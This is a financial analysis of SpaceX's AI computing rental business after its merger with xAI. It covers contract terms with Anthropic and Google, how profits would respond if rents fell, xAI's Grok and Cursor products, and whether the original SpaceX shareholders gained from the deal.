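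The totals are much larger than what the customers have committed to pay. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, its agreements would end in late April and late June 2027, and it would owe between $12 billion and $19 billion for 2027, depending on how the fee is split between the agreements. Google could leave by about the end of March.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer. Infobae reports that Anthropic mostly can't cancel them and must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. So if Anthropic needs less computing power than it has ordered, SpaceX will be the easiest supplier to drop.

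### How much depends on Anthropic?

Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its revenue to a "Customer B" in its third-quarter filing, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. That is about $5.0 billion, or two thirds of the AI segment's revenue. That customer's share was 19.5% in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

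A "Customer A" supplied another 16.6%, or $2.4 billion. Together, the two customers paid $7.4 billion, nearly as much as the whole AI segment took in. If all of that were AI revenue, almost nothing would be left for Cursor, Grok and advertising. Customer A is therefore more likely to be a buyer of launches or satellite services, such as the US government, than Google.

At the full rate, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, between 25% and 28% of the revenue SpaceX expects in the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic's share of revenue would fall even as its payments nearly double, but only if SpaceX finds a lot of other revenue. The three known contracts come to $12.5 billion a quarter, and Cursor, Grok and advertising would add a little over $2 billion at their recent pace. SpaceX needs another $10 billion to $14 billion to reach the AI revenue implied by its guidance. It may have undisclosed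 contracts, in which case it depends less on Anthropic than it appears to from the public figures.

This income also depends on whether customers can keep paying. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power from all suppliers. To pay SpaceX alone $9.3 billion a quarter, Anthropic would have to keep growing quickly or have investors cover the difference. Investors seem willing for now, since Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

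Reflection poses the same problem on a smaller scale. It has agreed to pay $1.8 billion a year, although investors last valued the company at $25 billion and it hadn't released a leading open-source model when it signed.

### Are short contracts an advantage?

The usual reply to Damodaran is that computing power is scarce and getting more expensive, so short leases benefit SpaceX by letting it raise prices at each renewal. Hargreaves Lansdown expects rental rates to keep rising even as SpaceX expands its capacity from 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September to about 3 at the end of the year.

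Demand has been strong. The ceiling on Anthropic's payments rose from $84.5 billion in September to $120.5 billion in October. In August, *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX had signed cloud deals worth $6.7 billion for the second half of the year.

It's harder to tell how much prices have risen. Google agreed to pay about $8,400 a month per chip, compared with about $3,800 in Anthropic's original deal a month earlier. But Google is probably getting newer and more powerful chips, which would explain some of the difference.

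In late November, Musk said rents were rising for the large, interconnected clusters that companies use to train AI models but falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. SpaceX's known customers rent at large scale, so it benefits from this split for now. But the falling rents also mean that chips are no longer scarce everywhere. If demand for training fell, SpaceX could split up a large cluster, but it would then be competing where prices are already dropping.

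Musk also said that Google wanted more capacity (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI*, 2026), but he didn't announce a new contract. In June, Google had described its agreement as short-term "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand. This suggests that Google may extend the agreement if its own data centers are late, but doesn't plan to rent from SpaceX long term.

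The larger problem with this reply is that Anthropic can leave too, so it can ask for a discount if rents fall, just as SpaceX can ask for more money if they rise. Short contracts make SpaceX's income follow the market, while most of its costs, including chips and loan repayments, stay the same. Landlords often accept a lower rent in return for a long lease to avoid this risk.

SpaceX chose the short terms partly so it could take the computers back. Musk gave that reason for the Anthropic deal, according to *SpaceX lands major AI computing contracts with Anthropic, Google* (Tekin, 2026), and the prospectus also mentions using the capacity for SpaceX's own projects.

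This is useful for SpaceX but uncomfortable for a customer that competes with it. In February, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". Financial Express' *‘I was wrong about Anthropic’, Elon Musk hails Claude Fable* reported that by July he considered Anthropic the leader in AI and promised never to cut it off "in a way that hurt them badly". Anthropic still has good reason not to rely on a rival's goodwill. It has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centers that other companies operate for it.

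On 11 November, an account on X claimed that Anthropic wouldn't extend the SpaceX contract beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. The rumor is weak evidence because nobody has reported a notice of cancellation. The date is plausible, though, since the last agreement could end in late June.

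### Does it matter which AI company wins?

Banks (2026) argues in *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack* that SpaceX now gets paid whichever AI lab wins. This is an advantage over a company that sells only its own models. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, for example, OpenAI would need more computers, and SpaceX could try to rent it the ones that Anthropic no longer wanted.

SpaceX can earn money from whichever AI company wins only if that company needs to rent computers. Google already owns large data centers, and the others are trying to secure more capacity of their own. A change in the ranking of AI companies is fairly unlikely to hurt SpaceX, but a surplus of computers could. High rents encourage everyone to build, including SpaceX, which in November announced plans to spend more than $74 billion on two new computing campuses. Hargreaves Lansdown expects the business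 to keep thriving while computing power is scarce, but finds it hard to vouch for forecasts after that.

SpaceX could also use the computers itself if its customers left, but its revenue from subscriptions and data licensing would have to grow 10 to 15 times to replace Anthropic's full fee. The value of this fallback depends on how good xAI's own products are.

### How good are xAI's own products?

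In March, a month after SpaceX's shareholders exchanged a fifth of their company for xAI in the merger, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nine of his eleven co-founders had left by then. The last two left later that month. xAI had also reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any office job.

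SpaceX bought Cursor as part of the rebuilding. In April, it obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion in its own shares, about twice what investors had valued Cursor at in November 2025 ($29.3 billion). SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in fees if it had decided not to buy.

Cursor is the best evidence that SpaceX can sell AI products as well as rent out computers. It contributed $608 million in revenue in 48 days, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid roughly 13 times annual revenue for it. SpaceX also expects to improve Grok with data on how programmers use Cursor. But Cursor already had customers when SpaceX bought it, so its sales are weak evidence that xAI can build a popular product itself.

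Grok improved quickly over the summer. Version 4.6, released in August, scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and trailed only two Anthropic models, Banks reported. Its output cost $6 per million tokens (pieces of words), compared with $30 for Sol and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that Grok also tied for first place with Claude Opus 5 on a separate index of how well models use tools and carry out tasks with several steps.

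In the same week, xAI released Grok Bot, a set of agents that learn a task by watching the user do it once and then continue doing it in the cloud. Damodaran thinks SpaceX needs this kind of product. SpaceX hasn't published separate revenue for it, so there is no way to tell yet whether many people will pay.

Grok soon lost its position. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. On 10 November, Musk called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and said the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Anthropic had introduced stronger models the day before. Musk expects Grok 5, which SpaceX was already training in June, to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but Anthropic may have moved ahead again by then.

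Tunguz calculates from SpaceX's prospectus that 21% of the people who use X or Grok each month use Grok's features, but hardly any of them pay. A model that is nearly as good as its rivals and much cheaper could still attract businesses, but so far rental income is far more important.

This also affects how SpaceX uses its computers. In late November, Musk warned that renting them out might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. He told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense, and he was sidelining internal projects such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. (The article puts rental at more than half of SpaceX's revenue, but that is the share of the whole AI segment. Rental alone is closer to 40%.)

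In June, SpaceX told investors that it had enough computers for both its customers and its own models. If it now has to choose, Damodaran's objection becomes stronger, because some of the computers it rents out could have been used for products that might have lasted longer. Renting may still be the right decision, because a chip that earns a high rent today is worth more to shareholders than one that trains an image generator few people pay for. But renting makes SpaceX more dependent on the shortage continuing.

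### What would a fall in rents do to profits?

Some figures for the cost of a gigawatt leave out the chips. For example, Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, based on a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first parts of Colossus II. That is $2.7 billion per gigawatt, which can't include the computers.

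Suppose instead that SpaceX spends $40 billion on a gigawatt, the middle of Hargreaves Lansdown's range, and that the equipment lasts five years on average. Depreciation is then $8 billion a year. Assume that electricity, staff and repairs cost another $2 billion.

We assume rent of $30 billion a year per gigawatt. This is the low end of SpaceX's forecast, which is $300 billion to $500 billion in revenue from 10 gigawatts, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 与 SpaceX 签署最高 845 亿美元算力协议，可提前 90 天发通知解除*. It is also close to the rate Anthropic agreed to in May, when it committed to $15 billion a year for chips that probably use about half a gigawatt.

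| Fall in rent | Rent per year, in $ billion | Yearly profit before interest and tax, in $ billion | Time to recover the $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 17 months |
| 30% | 21 | 11 | 25 months |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 37 months |
| 70% | 9 | −1 | longer than the equipment lasts |

If rents fall by half, profit falls by three quarters, because the costs stay the same. Still, the gigawatt remains profitable until rents have fallen by two thirds, so on these assumptions SpaceX could survive a large drop in prices.

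The result depends heavily on the assumed equipment life and starting rent. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years instead of five, depreciation rises to $13.3 billion a year, and halving the rent would wipe out the profit. The starting rent may also be too high. At the third quarter's average of about $18 billion a year per gigawatt, which includes the computers used for Grok, the gigawatt would make a profit of $8 billion a year, and halving the rent would turn that into a $1 billion loss.

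Leaving a data center empty is worse than renting it out at a low price, because an empty one earns nothing and still loses at least $8 billion a year in depreciation. If Anthropic left and SpaceX needed three months to find new customers at the same price, it would lose $9.3 billion in revenue, more than 20 times the AI segment's operating profit in the third quarter.

SpaceX does have some protection because it builds cheaply. Morningstar's article puts the construction cost of Colossus II at about a quarter of the industry benchmark, which implies a saving of roughly $8 billion per gigawatt. In a price war, competitors with higher costs would start losing money first. But chips make up most of the total cost, and SpaceX buys those from Nvidia, as many of its competitors do.

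The timing of a fall in rents would matter as much as its size, because SpaceX can accept a low rent on computers that have already earned back their cost but would lose money on new ones. If SpaceX built the 10 gigawatts it plans for 2027 and rents collapsed early the next year, about three quarters of its computers would be no more than a year old. The losses would come mainly from computers SpaceX has bought since the merger, rather than from those that came with xAI.

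## Did SpaceX's original shareholders gain from the merger?

People who held SpaceX stock before the merger have made money since. The deal valued each of their shares at $526.59. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026) also gives the equivalent value after the five-for-one split, $105.32. The stock was 25% above that, at $131.55, in late trading on 4 December, according to *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026).

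That isn't enough to show that the original shareholders "were the winners" in the deal, as Barron's put it in the column Mint reprinted. Without the merger, they would still own all of a fast-growing rocket and satellite company, and their shares might have gained even more.

### How has the share price moved?

The last column of the table shows roughly what the original shareholders' stock was worth at each point, calculated by scaling the deal's $1 trillion valuation of SpaceX by the share price. The high and low are from finanzen.at's *If You'd Invested $10,000 in SpaceX at Its IPO* (2026).

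| 2026 | Share price | Change since the merger | Original shareholders' stock, in $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February, merger (adjusted for the split) | $105.32 | | 1.00 |
| 11 June, IPO price | $135 | +28% | 1.28 |
| June high | $225.64 | +114% | 2.14 |
| Summer low | $104.83 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5 October | $171 | +62% | 1.62 |
| 20 October, before the results | $147.79 | +40% | 1.40 |
| 4 December, late trading | $131.55 | +25% | 1.25 |

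The stock first fell below its IPO price on 15 July. On 5 August it opened near $110, although SpaceX had just beaten revenue forecasts. *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally* (Evans, 2026) linked the fall to the jump in capital spending. At the low, the original shareholders had gained nothing from six months of owning xAI.

Few of SpaceX's original shareholders could have sold at the June high. Only 4.2% of the company's shares were available to trade at first, and early investors could first sell on 6 August, when the price was about half its peak. Up to 1.3 billion more shares became tradable on 22 October, Asianet Newsable reported, and the main restrictions end on 8 December.

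Tesla also affects SpaceX's share price. On the October earnings call, Musk disclosed that committees at both companies were considering a merger and said he favored one. Waters's *The SpaceX–Tesla Merger* reports that SpaceX's stock then rose about 8% in after-hours trading, so the jump wasn't purely a response to AI revenue. Part of the fall on 4 December came after Tesla's chair said there was no agreement yet.

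### How much would SpaceX be worth without xAI?

The original shareholders kept about 80% of the company. Leaving aside any shares issued later, they gained only if SpaceX alone would now be worth less than 80% of the combined company, which means the AI business must account for more than a fifth of the total. If the combined company is worth $2 trillion, for example, SpaceX alone would have to be worth less than $1.6 trillion, and the AI business would have to account for more than $400 billion.

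The limit is lower at actual share prices. SpaceX had a market value of about $2 trillion on 20 October, but the original shareholders' stock was worth about $1.4 trillion, or 70% of that. The rest belonged to xAI's former owners, IPO investors and Cursor's former owners, and the total also included Musk's 1.3 billion unearned shares.

For the same reason, SpaceX's headline valuation exaggerates the gain. It rose 40% between the merger and the IPO, from $1.25 trillion to about $1.75 trillion, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The share price rose only 28%.

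At the December price, SpaceX's original shareholders have gained from the merger if SpaceX alone would be worth less than about $1.25 trillion. It would have needed to gain 25% in ten months to reach that value, which is quite possible. Third-quarter revenue from rockets and Starlink was 47% higher than a year earlier, and SpaceX's private valuation had risen by 25% in the two months before the merger.

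Investors might also have paid more for a simpler company. In February, Axios quoted the view that everyone would be "super stoked" about a "clean SpaceX IPO" but more hesitant about a combination of several companies. This is weak evidence, because nobody knew about the rental contracts yet.

Without the merger, SpaceX would still have been exposed to AI. Winton expected most of SpaceX's future launches to serve AI computing anyway, according to the investor site Stocktwits. A separate SpaceX could have launched other companies' data centers, but it would have earned less from a shortage of computing power on the ground.

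### Is AI worth more than a fifth of the company?

SpaceX without xAI has no market price, but several analysts have valued the company's parts separately. Two valuations from the summer put a much higher value on rockets and Starlink than Morningstar and Damodaran did.

*SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026), written for the data firm PitchBook, valued those two businesses at about $1.5 trillion. Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley valued them at $136 a share, according to Barchart's *Wall Street’s SpaceX Sale*, or about $1.8 trillion. His target for the whole stock was $300 a share, which leaves up to $164 a share for AI.

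The table applies the break-even test to each valuation in two ways. The first assumes that the analyst is right about every part of SpaceX, and compares 80% of the total with the value of rockets and Starlink alone. The second compares the analyst's value for rockets and Starlink with the $1.25 trillion that the original shareholders' stock was worth on 4 December.

| Valuation | Rockets and Starlink, in $ trillion | AI's share of the total | Gain or loss if the analyst is right | Gain or loss at the December price |
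|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar, June | 0.61 | 22% | +2% | +104% |
| Damodaran, June | 1.0 | 20% | 0% | +25% |
| Granda, June | 1.5 | 44% | +43% | −17% |
| Morgan Stanley, July | 1.8 | 55% | +76% | −30% |

If the analysts are right about AI, the original shareholders at least broke even in every case. At the December price, they lost money under the two higher valuations of rockets and Starlink. The estimates of the analysts most optimistic about SpaceX therefore imply that the merger has cost the original shareholders money so far, because they gave up a fifth of a very valuable business. Those analysts would reply that the stock is undervalued.

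Jonas argued to investors in July that they were getting the AI business for free, because the stock was trading at about $108 and he thought rockets and Starlink alone were worth $136 a share. That was attractive to new buyers but bad news for anyone who had owned SpaceX before the merger. Those shareholders had given up a fifth of their company for a business that investors were treating as worthless. Without the shares issued for xAI, Jonas's estimate for rockets and Starlink would have been about $170 a share.

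Morgan Stanley's optimism also depends heavily on the distant future. It expects AI revenue to grow from $22 billion in 2026 to $190 billion in 2030 and $2.6 trillion in 2040, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális célár érkezett a SpaceX-re* (2026). The bank is also advising SpaceX on the possible Tesla merger, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), so it isn't a neutral observer.

The gap between Morningstar and PitchBook is harder to explain by different expectations for the business. Morningstar owns PitchBook, and Owens and Sharma used PitchBook's forecasts to value rockets and Starlink. They discounted the cash they expected those businesses to produce and got $611 billion. Granda instead looked at what investors pay for the revenue and growth of similar companies, and chose a multiple near the top of the range because Starlink is so profitable. At the median multiple, rockets and Starlink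 would be worth only $482 billion.

Granda's method is better for estimating what the stock might have sold for in June, while Morningstar's is more useful for judging whether the business can justify that price. But Granda's $1.5 trillion relies on the multiples investors were paying in June, and he warned that SpaceX would look far more expensive if investors started to care about free cash flow. SpaceX's stock has fallen by about a third since he wrote. Without the merger, SpaceX would probably have lost some of that $1.5 trillion too, so the 17% loss in the table is likely too large.

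The third-quarter results suggest that the AI business could be worth the required fifth. At $400 billion, it would be valued at 20 times its annualized adjusted Ebitda for the quarter, which is expensive for a business with such heavy depreciation. But if SpaceX meets its revenue guidance for early 2027 and keeps its margin, the multiple would fall to about 6. Much depends on the rental contracts, which the investment bank TD Cowen expects to provide about 60% of SpaceX's revenue in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*.

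The original shareholders have probably gained, but the margin is thin at the December price. The merger would be a clear success if a separate SpaceX were worth $1 trillion and a mistake if it were worth $1.5 trillion, and both values are plausible.

### How do the IPO and Cursor affect the sum?

Damodaran's valuation shows how the IPO money can distort the result. About $6 of his $100 a share was cash that SpaceX expected to raise from new investors. Counting that cash as part of the older businesses puts the original shareholders slightly behind. Excluding the cash, AI is worth $19 of the remaining $94, almost exactly a fifth, and the original shareholders break even.

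The IPO made little difference to SpaceX's original shareholders, because the new investors paid for their shares. If $135 a share was too high, the existing owners gained at the new investors' expense. By Damodaran's valuation, the IPO buyers overpaid by about $22 billion, or less than $2 for each existing share. SpaceX could also have sold overpriced shares without owning xAI.

The value of SpaceX's AI business now also includes Cursor, which didn't come with xAI. According to XTB's *Morgan Stanley Issues a “Space-Age” Forecast for SpaceX*, SpaceX paid for Cursor entirely in shares, which gave Cursor's owners about 3% of the company. Morgan Stanley expects Cursor to bring in $13 billion in 2027, or 19% of AI revenue, and the merger deserves at most partial credit for that.

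Root originally worried that xAI would consume the money Starlink earned. Starship was already using all of that money, so AI spending drew on the company's savings and outside investors instead. Cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. xAI had raised some of that money itself. Even if all $8.9 billion had belonged to SpaceX's original owners, it would be less than 1% of their stock's current value.

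Future spending matters much more. In August, Morgan Stanley forecast capital spending of $163 billion for 2027, most of it on AI, Evans reported. If SpaceX sold $100 billion of new stock at the December price, existing shareholders' stake would shrink by about 5%. They would be worse off only if the new data centers turned out to be worth less than they cost. But a separate SpaceX, which was close to funding itself, wouldn't have had to take that risk.

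### Was the extra risk worth it?

In February, Root also complained that SpaceX's shareholders now owned a riskier company. A merger can be a fair exchange on average and still be a bad deal for shareholders who want less risk.

In its first valuation in June, Morningstar assigned probabilities to three outcomes for the AI business. The table applies the 80% rule to each outcome and compares the result with keeping all of the $611 billion in rockets and Starlink.

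| Outcome for AI | Probability | Value of AI, in $ billion | Result for the original shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers in orbit fail | 43% | −81 | −31% |
| They work and win a small part of the market | 50% | 230 | +10% |
| They beat data centers on the ground | 7% | 1,300 | +150% |

The average result is a gain of about 2%. Many investors would turn down a gain that small if it came with a 43% chance of losing nearly a third of their money, so based on what Morningstar believed in June, Root was right to worry about risk.

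The merger now looks better for SpaceX's original shareholders than it did before. Morningstar's October estimates value the AI business at about $28 a share and rockets and Starlink at $35, which would leave those shareholders 44% better off than without the merger.

In *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, Damodaran was less troubled by the risk. He argued that much of it was specific to SpaceX, so investors who own many stocks can spread it, and that any extreme surprises were more likely to be good than bad. This argument is reasonable for a pension fund but less comforting for a SpaceX employee whose savings were mostly in company stock and who couldn't sell until August.

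By June, Damodaran was most concerned that SpaceX would overreach in AI. In *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!*, he pointed out that shareholders could do little to stop Musk from spending more, even after it became clear that the market was smaller than expected or that xAI's products were worse than its competitors'. The original shareholders had accepted Musk's control when the company made rockets and satellites, but after the merger he had the same control over a much larger and less certain investment.

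The stock has been volatile, but xAI isn't the only reason. Granda predicted swings of 20% to 30% partly because so few shares were available to trade and small investors had bought nearly 30% of the offering. SpaceX could have had the same problem without xAI.

The fall on 4 December is better evidence of the new risk. AI stocks dropped that day after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly 20% below its target, according to finanzen.at's *Why SpaceX Stock Is Down Today* (2026). SpaceX fell by about 5%, more than twice as much as the Nasdaq, though the Tesla news contributed. OpenAI isn't one of SpaceX's known rental customers, and a year earlier OpenAI's sales would have had little effect on the value of a SpaceX share.
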